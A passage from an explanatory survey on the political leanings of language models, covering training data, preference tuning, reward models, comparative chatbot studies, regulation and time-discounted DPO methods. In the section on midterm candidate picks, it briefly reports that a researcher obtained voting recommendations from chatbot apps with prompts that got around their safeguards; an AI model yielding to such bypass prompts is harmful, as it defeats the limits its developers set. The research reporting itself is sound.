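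Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The imbalance was largest in the data for supervised fine-tuning and DPO, although those datasets contained less political material overall. In validation tests, the classifier missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger.

Each correlation compares only eight pairs of numbers, one per policy issue, so the average of 0.88 is weaker evidence than it seems that models copy the politics of their training text. The political positions in the four pretraining datasets are also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between datasets, so a model that matches one will match the others almost as well. The correlations can't show which dataset a model's views came from, or whether changing the data would change those views.

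OLMo 3 leaned in the same direction on each issue before any fine-tuning as it did afterwards, though its early answers were less consistent. Its preference data therefore didn't create these leanings, but may have helped to strengthen or preserve them. Only OLMo 3 has public data for every stage, so nobody can repeat this comparison on the other two models.

Preference training and supervised fine-tuning can also hide a leaning without removing it. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after these stages. Using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, Tam found a direction in the tuned model's internal activity that separates the parties. Given one tweet from each party, a score along this direction correctly identifies the Republican one about 94% of the time.

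Both versions of the model then completed 84 sentences. Before tuning, the model often took a side, and which side depended on the sentence. It called access to abortion "a right, not a privilege" but wrote that Medicare for All would be "a disaster for the American people". After tuning, it described the issue or listed arguments from several perspectives. The range of its scores along the partisan direction shrank by more than three-quarters.

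Tam also found five smaller patterns of activity linked to recognizable political content, such as attacks on President Biden. They were sometimes active in the untuned model but never in the tuned one. Artificially adding one of these patterns made the untuned model's text partisan, while the tuned model's text stayed balanced. In earlier work, however, pushing the tuned model along the whole partisan direction changed the positions it took. Tuning had therefore left the partisan information in the model but mostly kept it from affecting the text.

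This evidence comes from a single model, and the partisan direction was fitted to the tuned version, so scores for the untuned version are harder to interpret. Llama 3.1's tuning combined supervised fine-tuning, selection of the best answers and DPO, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the neutrality came from preference data. Supervised fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's conversations made other Llama models more neutral without any preference labels.

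### Political lean in reward models

A reward model's scores can reflect more than annotators' preferences, because developers build it from a language model that already has leanings. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared the scores that reward models gave to left-leaning and right-leaning statements. Nearly all the models favoured the left-leaning ones, including models that the researchers had trained only to prefer true statements to false ones. Neither political content in the training data nor differences in writing style seemed to explain this.

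The models' political lean varied by issue, which a single left-right score would not have shown. They favoured left-leaning positions on climate, energy and labour unions, but right-leaning positions on taxes.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with the American groups in OpinionQA. The models differed in how closely they matched the public as a whole, but the ranking of groups from best to worst matched was broadly similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The closest matches were people from the South and people with less formal education. Groups with strong political ideologies tended to rank lower.

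This doesn't contradict the left lean in the earlier study, because the two used different measures. The earlier study measured which of two opposing statements scored higher. Elle converted the scores for all of a question's options into percentages and compared them with the group's answers. A reward model that scores every option about equally will best match a group whose answers are evenly divided. Elle's ranking may therefore partly reflect how divided each group is.

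*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that reward models inherit values. The researchers had ten leading reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as a reply to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models based on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those based on Google's Gemma gave higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

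In one case, a developer trained two reward models on the same preference data, one built on Llama and the other on Gemma. The Llama version gave its top scores to variations of "Freedom" and the Gemma version to variations of "Love". The base models showed the same difference before any preference or instruction training.

Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models on both base models, using the same data and settings. The difference reappeared and persisted when they varied the source and amount of preference data. One-word replies are a narrow test, and a preference for "love" over "freedom" may not affect an answer about housing policy. But the experiment shows that two developers could collect the same labels from the same people and still get reward models with different values.

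### How much preference data can explain

In the open models that researchers have studied most closely, preference data probably account for only a small part of a model's default political leaning. The models leaned in much the same directions before preference training, and annotators for popular datasets seldom have to choose between opposing positions. Preference data probably account for more of a model's default tone, length and formatting, because the two answers annotators compare often differ in these ways even when they take the same side.

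It isn't possible to say what percentage of a model's default comes from preference data, because the effect of a label depends on the other stages of training. If 62% of labels favour an answer, one model can end up giving that answer 99% of the time, while another that started out favouring the other answer gives it 57% of the time. A study that changed only the labels would give a different result for each starting model and each algorithm.

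The leading commercial models may also differ from the open ones, since their developers don't publish the preference data. If a company had its annotators choose between many pairs of answers that took opposite sides, and trained on those choices with DPO, the annotators' politics could have a large effect on the model's default. The company might not notice, because standard preference records don't show whose politics the choices reflect.

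## How partisan or national are the defaults of models in use?

Most leading chatbots lean left by the standards of American party politics when asked about contested issues. Google's Gemini usually presents both sides, and Elon Musk's Grok has leaned right in some tests from 2026. A Swedish study found most models near the political middle. The results differ partly because researchers gave the models different tasks and compared their answers with the views of different populations.

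### Thirty questions about American politics

In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions, such as whether the United States should abolish the death penalty, to 24 models from eight companies. They then asked 10,007 Americans to compare the answers in pairs and judge their slant. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), people, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) lists Gemini as the most neutral and OpenAI's models as the most slanted.

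Hall writes in Free Systems' *AI’s Political Architecture* that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers without a slant. Both parties therefore seem to prefer neutrality, although Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did. But some people may have called an answer neutral because they liked it.

The Washington Post reused the questions in June 2026 for *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026). The newspaper limited answers to 30 words and sorted them by whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. It sent the questions through APIs, the interfaces that software developers use, rather than the chatbot apps. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* gives the results by model.

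| Model | Only left-leaning | Only right-leaning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Anthropic's Claude | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

GPT-5.5 endorsed higher taxes on the wealthy, single-payer health care and electing the president by popular vote. Grok leaned left by only about two questions out of 30, which could easily be due to the choice of questions.

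Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room to give context. This is a fair point, since a model limited to 30 words may drop the weaker side of an argument, but Gemini gave both sides in nearly every answer under the same limit. OpenAI and Google said they couldn't reproduce the one-sided answers from their models. Schaul had asked every question five times, and the shares stayed fairly stable.

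### Writing tasks before the Swedish election

People often ask a chatbot to write something without asking for its opinion. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) examined the stances models take in such texts, using Swedish requests shortly before Sweden's September election. The researchers combined 107 policy proposals, mostly from online quizzes that match voters with parties, with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, policy briefs and tweets. Each request had a neutral version, one in favour of the proposal and one against it. Six models produced about 148,000 texts, which Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled on a five-point scale from wholly supportive to wholly opposed. The researchers had not yet finished checking these labels against human ones.

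With neutral requests, GPT's texts were mostly balanced on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok's were mostly one-sided and supportive on 50, and DeepSeek's on 38. No model mostly opposed any proposal, even though the list included both lower income taxes and a new wealth tax. One reason may be that a request to write an argument about lower taxes can be read as a request to argue for them. A model's support for a single proposal is therefore weak evidence of its politics, and comparing models that received the same request is more useful.

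Grok was the outlier in those comparisons. On a scale from −2 (opposed) to +2 (supportive), it scored +1.22 on making health and school staff report undocumented migrants, while the other five models averaged −0.03. On a third legal gender, Grok scored −0.46 and the others averaged +0.83. Grok was also more supportive than the others of deporting dual citizens, banning burqas in public and imprisoning children.

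To compare models with parties, the researchers averaged the gap between their positions over the 97 proposals for which they knew every party's view:

$$D_{mp} = \frac{1}{97}\sum_{i=1}^{97}\left|b_{mi} - p_{pi}\right|$$

Here $b_{mi}$ is model $m$'s average score on proposal $i$, and $p_{pi}$ is party $p$'s position. All six models were closest to the centre-left Social Democrats, at distances of 1.45 to 1.52. However, Grok was almost as close to the centre-right Moderates, and no model was significantly closer to one party than to another once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons.

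These distances are hard to interpret because the parties' positions could only be −2, −1, +1 or +2. A model that wrote perfectly balanced text on every issue would always score 0. It would be at least 1 point from every party, and closest to the party that gave the fewest strong answers (−2 or +2). The Social Democrats may therefore rank closest partly because they gave milder answers.

Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes the overall result fairly, but a model that is moderate on average can still take strong positions on particular issues. Grok, for example, took strong positions on migration and gender but was about as far from the Social Democrats overall as the other models were.

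### Making a model pick a candidate

In October 2026 Convovo, a research and design studio, asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in the American midterm elections, telling them to name one candidate and not to hedge. Both models could search the web, and each answered three times for each of 479 races. GPT picked the Democrat in 97% of its answers and Grok picked the Republican in 92%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises TechCrunch's report on the results.

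Those percentages leave out refusals and minor candidates, according to *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), which draws on Convovo's published data. GPT refused 313 times out of 1,437 and Grok refused 375 times. GPT recommended a Democrat in 75% of all its answers, and Grok recommended a Republican in 66%. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones, so the models weren't simply backing likely winners.

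OpenAI objected that the test used a developer interface and required a recommendation, which ChatGPT declines to give. Convovo had also found that both companies' apps refused to give one. Tapan Parikh, who led the study, later got recommendations from the apps with simple prompts that got around their safeguards. Parikh argues that the same leaning could affect answers to less direct questions, such as which issues matter most in an election, but the forced choices don't test that.

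The models' web searches may explain some of the difference. Grok's results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers, while GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. In a follow-up on 30 races without search, GPT still picked 24 Democrats and one Republican. Grok refused in 27 races and picked Democrats in the other three. Convovo then repeated the test on all 479 races, and in 441 of them Grok refused all three times it was asked.

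Parikh concluded that GPT's preference comes from the model itself and Grok's from its searches. The evidence is incomplete, because the follow-up also gave the models the candidates' names and parties, which the original prompt did not. Every request to Grok also included about 1,240 tokens (words or parts of words) of extra input that the researchers could not see or remove.

### Why the verdicts disagree

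Suppose a model slightly favors higher taxes on the rich. Its essay might give both sides nearly equal space, and a classifier would label it neutral. A voter who opposes the tax might notice the small imbalance and call the essay left-leaning. If the model is forced to choose, it could pick the tax every time. Forced choices therefore show the direction of a leaning but can make a slight one look overwhelming.

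Biased answers can lean consistently in one direction even if a model seldom gives them. The company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's leaned mainly right. This is compatible with the Post's finding that Gemini is usually balanced, because the few one-sided answers Gemini gave the Post all leaned left. Forum AI's headline figure, that 90% of election answers failed, also counts errors and poor sources, so it doesn't measure political bias.

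AI models that grade the answers can add their own distortions. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that models often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content.

### The centre depends on the country and year

Support for tax-funded health care for everyone counts as left-wing in the United States but is unremarkable in Sweden, where such a system already exists and no party in parliament wants to abolish it. Bruinsma and colleagues note that an American study with a similar design put all its models closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. In *The Road to MechaHitler*, the economist Paul Krugman describes the Democrats as much like a European social democratic party. If he is right, the same views could make a model look left-wing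 in the United States and moderate in Sweden.

Parties also change their positions over time. The Swedish Social Democrats have shifted to the right on crime and defence, so a model that matched them a few years ago might now look left-wing on those issues. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports on a Danish study that compared models with candidates' answers to a quiz from the 2022 election. The models came out in the centre or to its left, relative to Danish politics in 2022.

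Another possible standard is the average citizen. Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025) used it in *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* and found that ChatGPT's values differed from the average American's. This standard can conflict with balance between parties. Most Americans have supported the death penalty for decades, so an answer that gives both sides equal space overrepresents opponents relative to the public.

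### Which countries do models resemble?

Models have tended to give Western answers to survey questions. Durmus and colleagues compared an early Anthropic model's answers with the polls in GlobalOpinionQA and found that the answers were closest to opinion in the United States and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish didn't reliably make the answers match the views of people who speak those languages.

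Later studies disagree about how much the language of a question matters. Some of the differences they report may come from translation errors or small changes in wording. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, controlled for wording by asking each question in several ways. They tested 15 models in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, then analysed the six that answered consistently enough. Language made little difference overall, although answers in German, Spanish and Italian favoured environmental protection somewhat more than those in English.

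The study then tuned two models towards left-wing or right-wing views with DPO, using only English party manifestos. The models' positions shifted by almost the same amount in all five languages. Preferences collected in English could therefore change the answers that German or Italian users receive. The study covers only Western languages, so it doesn't show whether the same would happen in Hindi or Arabic. The models it tested were also fairly small or old.

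Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, avoided opinion questions and measured how well models predict each party's own writing. One of their measures is the number of bits a model needs per character:

$$\mathrm{BPC}(t) = -\frac{1}{C(t)}\log_2 P(t)$$

$P(t)$ is the probability the model assigns to text $t$, and $C(t)$ is the text's length in characters. A lower figure means the text is more predictable to the model. The researchers ranked five party families in each of ten languages, on a scale where every family would score 2 if treated equally. Social democrats scored 3.0–3.3 and nationalists 0.4–0.8.

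Models also tend to translate a party's speeches worse when they predict its texts less accurately, so nationalist politicians may get worse results even from a model whose answers favor no party. The gap was about the same before and after instruction tuning, which suggests that preference data isn't its main source.

Although models resemble Western opinion, a study by Meta's Oversight Board found in July 2026 that leading chatbots were far more willing to criticise democratic leaders than authoritarian ones, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026). The article raises the concern that chatbots are extending state censorship across borders. Chatbots may criticise democratic leaders more because a free press publishes more criticism for models to learn from, or because companies avoid answers that could cause legal trouble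 abroad.

### Inherited and deliberate defaults

Most large developers say they want political neutrality. Google describes Gemini as balanced by design, Anthropic says it trains Claude to treat different viewpoints equally, and OpenAI says ChatGPT is objective by default. If their models still lean left, the cause is probably the training process rather than a decision to favour one party. Gab says it built Arya on "conservative principles", yet half the time the model gave only left-leaning arguments.

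OpenAI and Anthropic have published their own tests for political bias. OpenAI's covers five kinds of bias, while Anthropic's measures even-handedness and has public code. Both use AI models as graders. Hall objects that a model may share the bias it is supposed to detect, and reports that AI ratings of slant often differ from those of Americans. He also doubts that the public will trust companies to grade themselves.

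Grok is the clearest example of a developer trying to change a default. In July 2025, xAI added an instruction to Grok's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation) to assume that some media information is biased. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported that Grok then described electing more Democrats as "detrimental" in a reply to a user. Yet in Hall's results from late that summer, Americans rated Grok the most left-leaning of the major models. Musk and xAI were still trying to change the default in March 2026, when they promoted Grok 4.20 as the least "politically correct" chatbot (Miller, 2026, *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*).

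In July 2025, President Trump signed an order that bars federal agencies from buying models that fail a test of "ideological neutrality", according to The New Republic. The order calls for "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and directs developers not to intentionally build partisan judgments into them. It applies to government purchases, but companies may prefer to change a single model for all their customers.

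In December 2025 guidance, the White House budget office told agencies to put the order's principles into contracts and to collect documents about how vendors built and tested their models. The guidance doesn't set a numerical limit on political bias or specify which public defines the centre. A company could therefore meet the paperwork requirements with a model that most Americans consider slanted.

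In the same month as the order, Missouri's attorney general sent demand letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism.

Since August 2023, China has required providers of chatbots offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that threatens state power or national unity. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model must refuse at least 95% of questions sampled from a list it shouldn't answer, and at most 5% of those sampled from a list it should answer. The second list includes questions about China's political system and history.

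These rules don't determine a model's position on every country's politics. DeepSeek has to follow them in China, but its answers to the Post's questions about American politics were much like OpenAI's.

### Is a political leaning harmful?

The main argument that these biases are harmful is that chatbots can change people's opinions without their noticing. Bruinsma and colleagues cite experiments in which biased writing assistants shifted users' attitudes. If most popular models lean the same way, switching between them does little to expose people to other views. Critics quoted by Fox News complain that companies hide how their models choose sources, so users can't easily correct for a bias.

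It's less clear how many people this affects. Hall and co-authors estimated that one in five Americans ask ChatGPT about politics, but a Pew survey found that only 8% use chatbots for election information. Neither figure includes people who read AI-written political text online.

One reply is that some answers look left-wing or right-wing because the facts favour one side. A model that reports well-established evidence shouldn't invent an opposing case to appear balanced. Hall favours neutrality on questions of value but argues that it shouldn't apply to everything, citing a 2024 Gemini response that it was up to each person to decide whether Hitler or Musk's tweets had done more harm to society.

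However, facts can't explain the whole pattern. Westwood and colleagues mostly chose questions that involve trade-offs between values, and models still leaned left. Expert opinion can't fully explain it either. Economists can estimate how much a wealth tax would raise, but their estimates don't settle how much inequality is acceptable.

Others argue that balance is itself a political choice. In the Post's test, Gemini was the only model to give an argument for using the military to conquer territory for its resources, and it also gave arguments against. The communication scholar Ceren Budak told the Post that neutrality is only one value among several, and worries more about harm to vulnerable groups. Developers have to decide which positions their models should present arguments for, and people will disagree about that too.

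### Have defaults changed between versions?

Some models' political defaults have changed over time, but few researchers have repeated the same test. ChatGPT at one point wrote a poem about Biden but refused to write one about Trump. Brookings' *The politics of AI* confirmed the refusal in mid-April 2023 and found that ChatGPT no longer refused by early May. Weeber and colleagues cite a study in which later versions of ChatGPT gave less left-leaning answers than earlier ones. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* compared seven chatbots on political quizzes and found that only Grok had changed much in response to politics in Washington.

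Grok seems to have moved to the right. Tangermann reports in *Futurism* that an earlier version's answer to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was that Kamala Harris would make the better president. In Convovo's October 2026 test, Grok 4.7's recommendations were overwhelmingly for Republicans. But the evidence on the earlier version is a single exchange, and the Convovo result depended at least partly on web search.

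The two tests built on Westwood's questions offer a better comparison. Gemini was the most balanced model and OpenAI's models were the most slanted in both the May 2025 results and the Post's 2026 test. But the Post used shorter answers and a reporter's judgment instead of public ratings, so the size of any change is unknown.

MIT researchers used a design better suited to tracking change. They asked a dozen models 12,000 election questions almost every day from July to November 2024 and collected more than 16 million answers (Fortune, 2025). Repeating the questions this often can show when a default changed, and a record of model updates can help explain why.

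Repeated public ratings would also need to include some saved answers, in case Americans' idea of the centre moves between surveys.

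## What happens when a model is trained on old preferences?

A model trained on old preference data learns what most of the labels favour, even if people have since changed their minds. Son and colleagues developed a version of DPO that gives recent labels more weight, and in simulations it predicted current preferences better than ordinary DPO. Evidence on how it would handle real changes in taste is much more limited. Another team trained models on real judgments from earlier years, and the models did clearly worse on later years in two of five tasks.

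Suppose a developer collects the same number of labels each week for 100 weeks, all comparing answer A with answer B. For the first 80 weeks, 70% of people prefer A. Then tastes change, and for the last 20 weeks only 30% do. Across all the labels, support for A is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%. Ordinary training fits a single score gap to this figure and treats the labels for B as errors. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer and β is 0.1, as in the free-bus example, full tuning makes it choose A 99.3% of the time, although 70% of people now prefer B.

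A smaller change would have done no harm here. If support for A had fallen only from 70% to 55%, the same training would still favour the more popular answer.

*Controllable AI* (2026) points out that the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model limits how far a model can follow an outdated reward but doesn't update the reward.

### Giving recent labels more weight

The method is called non-stationary direct preference optimization (NS-DPO), where "non-stationary" means changing over time. It starts from a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which each answer's score depends on the date:

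$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, t) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1,t) - r(x,y_2,t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the time step, such as a week or a month, in which someone made the choice. Statisticians had already used this model for sports tournaments, where teams get better or worse. In the example above, the score gap between A and B is 0.85 for the first 80 weeks and −0.85 afterwards.

Estimating separate scores for every week would take a great deal of data. NS-DPO estimates only the current scores and treats older labels as weaker evidence about them. Using $s$ again for how far training has moved an answer's probability, the loss is

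$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NS}} = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1} \log \sigma\big(\beta\, s(x_i,y_{w,i}) - \beta\, s(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

where $T$ is the present and $t_i$ is the time step of label $i$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Labels from the latest step have a weight of 1, those from the step before have a weight of $\gamma$, and those from the step before that have a weight of $\gamma^2$. If $\gamma$ were 1, all labels would count equally and the method would be ordinary DPO. The weighting adds almost nothing to the cost of training.

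With a discount of 0.95, a label's weight halves about every 13.5 steps. The total weight of 100 steps is

$$1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2 + \dots + 0.95^{99} = \frac{1 - 0.95^{100}}{1 - 0.95} \approx 19.9$$

so 100 steps of labels together weigh about as much as 20 new ones. The loss of precision is smaller than this suggests. By the formula for effective sample size, the result is about as precise as one from 39 equally weighted steps. If preferences haven't changed, the discount therefore wastes about three-fifths of the data.

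In the example, the last 20 weeks now have 65% of the weight. Weighted support for A falls from 62% to 44%, and the tuned model gives A about 9% of the time. Actual support is 30%, so the scores are still out of date, but the model now usually gives the answer most people now prefer.

How quickly a label loses weight also depends on the length of each step. A discount of 0.95 halves the weight in about three months if each step is a week, but in more than 13 years if each step is a year. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) suggests that a society's values change over years, decades or even centuries, while the context in which people use a system can change much faster. A single discount for all labels therefore can't suit both kinds of change.

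### What the theory guarantees

The mathematical analysis doesn't assume that preferences change steadily or at a particular moment. It only limits the total amount of change:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \big\lVert \theta^*_{t+1} - \theta^*_t \big\rVert_2 \le B_T$$

Here $\theta^*_t$ is the set of best model parameters at time $t$, and the double bars denote the distance between two such sets. The limit $B_T$ applies to the total distance the best parameters move over time. If preferences change and then change back, moving the best parameters a distance of 1 each way, that counts as 2 toward the limit.

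NS-DPO's errors have two sources. Learning error comes from having a limited number of labels, and tracking error comes from labels that reflect earlier preferences. A stronger discount reduces tracking error but increases learning error. To balance the two, Son and colleagues set

$$\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{B_T}{d\,T}}$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters. More drift calls for a stronger discount. In their smallest simulation, $d$ is 8 and the best parameters move about 3.1 over 100 steps, so the formula gives a discount of about 0.94.

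They measure success by regret, which is how much worse the trained model's answers are than the best model's answers, according to people's current preferences:

$$R_T = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*_T}\, r(x,y,T) - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \hat{\pi}}\, r(x,y,T)\Big]$$

The first term is the average score of answers from the best model, $\pi^*_T$, and the second is the average for the trained model, $\hat{\pi}$. With $n$ labels, the theorem states that with high probability

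$$R_T = \tilde{O}\big(d\, B_T^{1/2}\, n^{-1/4}\big)$$

where $\tilde{O}$ means that the formula leaves out constants and slowly growing logarithmic terms. Without drift, standard methods achieve a rate of $n^{-1/2}$. Halving the limit on regret therefore takes four times as many labels when preferences are stable, but 16 times as many when they drift.

That comparison holds $B_T$ fixed. If preferences keep changing at a steady pace, $B_T$ grows with the length of the collection period, and collecting data for longer no longer improves the guarantee. The developer also has to know $B_T$ in advance, which nobody does for real preferences. The proof covers only models that score an answer by adding up weighted features, so it is only a guide to how NS-DPO might behave in a full language model.

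### Simulated changes in preference

Son and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 7B. In one experiment, they used GlobalOpinionQA's national polls to simulate a gradual change in preferences over 100 time steps. The labels followed American opinion for the first third, moved towards opinion in Germany, Japan or Brazil during the second, and followed that country's opinion for the last. The researchers kept only answers whose popularity in the two countries differed by at least 20 percentage points.

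The models then predicted the second country's preferences on new questions. NS-DPO was right more than 60% of the time and ordinary DPO about 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. Some errors were unavoidable because the researchers drew each label at random from a country's percentages, so even a model that knew those percentages would get some wrong.

They also tried writing the time step into the prompt and training with ordinary DPO, which made no meaningful difference. This is a little surprising, because *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) found that a time cue made four open models more likely to give a newer fact instead of an outdated one. The results may differ because those models had already been trained on dated text about the facts, whereas Llama had learned nothing about the step numbers before this training.

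Sudden changes produced larger gaps. In another experiment, one reward model determined the preferred answers up to a certain step, and a different one determined them after that. The table shows how much of the data came after the switch and how much weight NS-DPO gave that portion.

| First step with new preferences | Share of labels with new preferences | Share of weight at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
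| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |

NS-DPO's lead grew as the switch came later, up to about 20 percentage points. But if every label had reversed and only the last ten steps had contained the new preferences, those steps would have had 40% of the weight, and NS-DPO would also have learned the old preferences despite its discounting.

The two methods performed about equally when 70% or fewer of the labels differed between the reward models, and when there was no switch. With 10,000 training records, the precision lost to discounting apparently made little difference. That loss could matter more for a small group or a rare topic.

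In another experiment, the labels switched from favouring helpful answers to favouring safe ones. NS-DPO again did better, but the researchers had used the date of the switch to set its discount, which gave each label from before the switch less than 1% of the newest label's weight. A developer working with real data would first have to find that date.

### When newer labels are a worse guide

The people in these experiments did not change their preferences. In the country experiment, researchers took labels from different groups of people and arranged them as if they were from different times. If a developer hired American annotators first and German ones later, NS-DPO would likewise learn German preferences and largely drop American ones, even though both groups still held their original views.

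The switch from helpfulness to safety is more like a company giving its annotators new instructions. Companies do this, but they know the date of the change and can set the old labels aside. Son and colleagues also give the everyday example of asking how well language models do maths, where a good answer in 2025 differed from one in 2020. The facts had changed, so even someone whose tastes stayed the same would want the newer answer.

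The simulated changes were also large. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, models' errors grew only slightly as their training data aged, though the data aged by days rather than years.

Discounting older labels works well if the newest ones best predict what people will want next, but it can do harm if they reflect a passing reaction. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A for 92 weeks, then a scandal cuts this to 20% for the last eight. Weighting all labels equally puts support for A at 57%, while NS-DPO with a discount of 0.95 puts it at 46%. After full tuning with a β of 0.1, the model trained on equally weighted labels gives A 94% of the time, and the one trained with discounting gives it 19% of the time. If people return to their old view a month later, the older labels would have predicted their preferences better.

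Discounting older labels can also remove nearly all of a group's influence. Suppose older people supply all the labels in the first 20 weeks and younger people supply the rest. Older people then account for 20% of the labels but only 1.1% of the weight, even if neither group's preferences have changed. A developer who recorded people's ages could discount within each group and then rescale the weights so that older people again account for 20%. This would keep older people's preferences in the model, but the evidence for those preferences would still come from the first 20 weeks.

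The discount also doesn't apply to every stage of training. Before using NS-DPO, Son and colleagues trained the model to imitate the dataset's chosen answers, including outdated ones. Bhatia and colleagues found that DPO strengthens a model's existing stance more easily than it establishes an opposing one. Old preferences learned in the earlier stage could therefore persist even when NS-DPO gives their labels little weight.

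### Other ways to handle old labels

A sliding window gives full weight to labels from the most recent steps and drops everything older. Son and colleagues compared it with NS-DPO in a small simulation where preferences were stable for the final third of 100 steps. The window worked best at 33 steps, which matched the stable period. Longer windows included conflicting labels, and a 10-step window reached about the same final accuracy but took longer to train. NS-DPO was less sensitive to its discount setting, with accuracy above 80% for any value between 0.5 and 0.97.

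Weights can also fall quickly at first and then more slowly. *What Makes LLMs Effective Sequential Recommenders?* (2025) divides the strength of a preference by the square root of its age. A preference from 100 steps ago then counts a tenth as much as one from a single step ago, compared with less than 1% under a discount of 0.95 per step. The method uses the result to set by how much the preferred item should outscore the other, rather than to weight the loss.

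Noise-robust DPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan introduced in 2024, keeps every label at full weight but allows for a known share $\varepsilon$ of them being the wrong way round. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\varepsilon} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

where $\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)$ is the ordinary DPO loss with the two answers swapped. If everyone now prefers B but 30% of the labels are old ones for A, setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.3 corrects the observed 70% support for B to 100%. The method's regret shrinks at the same $n^{-1/4}$ rate as NS-DPO's. But it needs errors to be a minority. If 80% of the labels are outdated, they look like the true preference and the new labels look like the mistakes. Only dates can show which is which.

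Some newer methods are designed to forget selectively. *PEARL* (2026) is intended for cases where only some users change. In one of its simulations, the preferences of 75% of users gradually reversed over three rounds of training and then stayed fixed. Every method got worse during those three rounds. PEARL, which used some of that time to explore what users now liked, then recovered and finished 3.6 points ahead of a method that always chose the option that looked best at the time.

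*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes avoiding retraining by inferring current preferences from a few examples supplied with the request. It found that simply showing a model pairs of answers isn't enough. *ARF-RLHF* (2025) updates its scoring of answers as feedback comes in. It notes that fixed scores can become outdated, while constantly changing ones can make training unstable.

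Developers could also wait for evidence that preferences have changed before discounting older data. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats detecting a change and deciding how to respond as separate steps. After detecting a change, a developer can use its date to decide which data to keep. In *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), programs that restarted their learning only after detecting a sudden change earned more reward than those that restarted on a schedule.

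Those programs received a reward signal throughout, whereas preference labels arrive more slowly and are noisier. A developer may need many labels to tell an abrupt change in preferences from temporary noise, and a gradual change may never produce a clear break. Still, this approach avoids discarding good data when preferences haven't changed.

### Collecting new labels

None of these methods can reveal a change that happened after data collection ended. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves a version of this for a user whose preference switches at unknown times. If the model never receives feedback on what it does, its expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of interactions. If it gets clear feedback and updates after its first mistake following each switch, its expected number of mistakes grows only with the number of switches. The proof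 assumes that the feedback always identifies the right choice, which real users' feedback often doesn't.

Yeh and colleagues suggest regularly collecting preferences on a fixed set of prompts, as researchers in information retrieval do with shared tests. To save money, developers could ask more often about topics where values are changing quickly. Yeh and colleagues also warn against fitting a model too closely to short-term trends. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends regular audits and calibration tasks to catch changes in how annotators label. These checks would be more informative if they reused the same answers as well as the same prompts.

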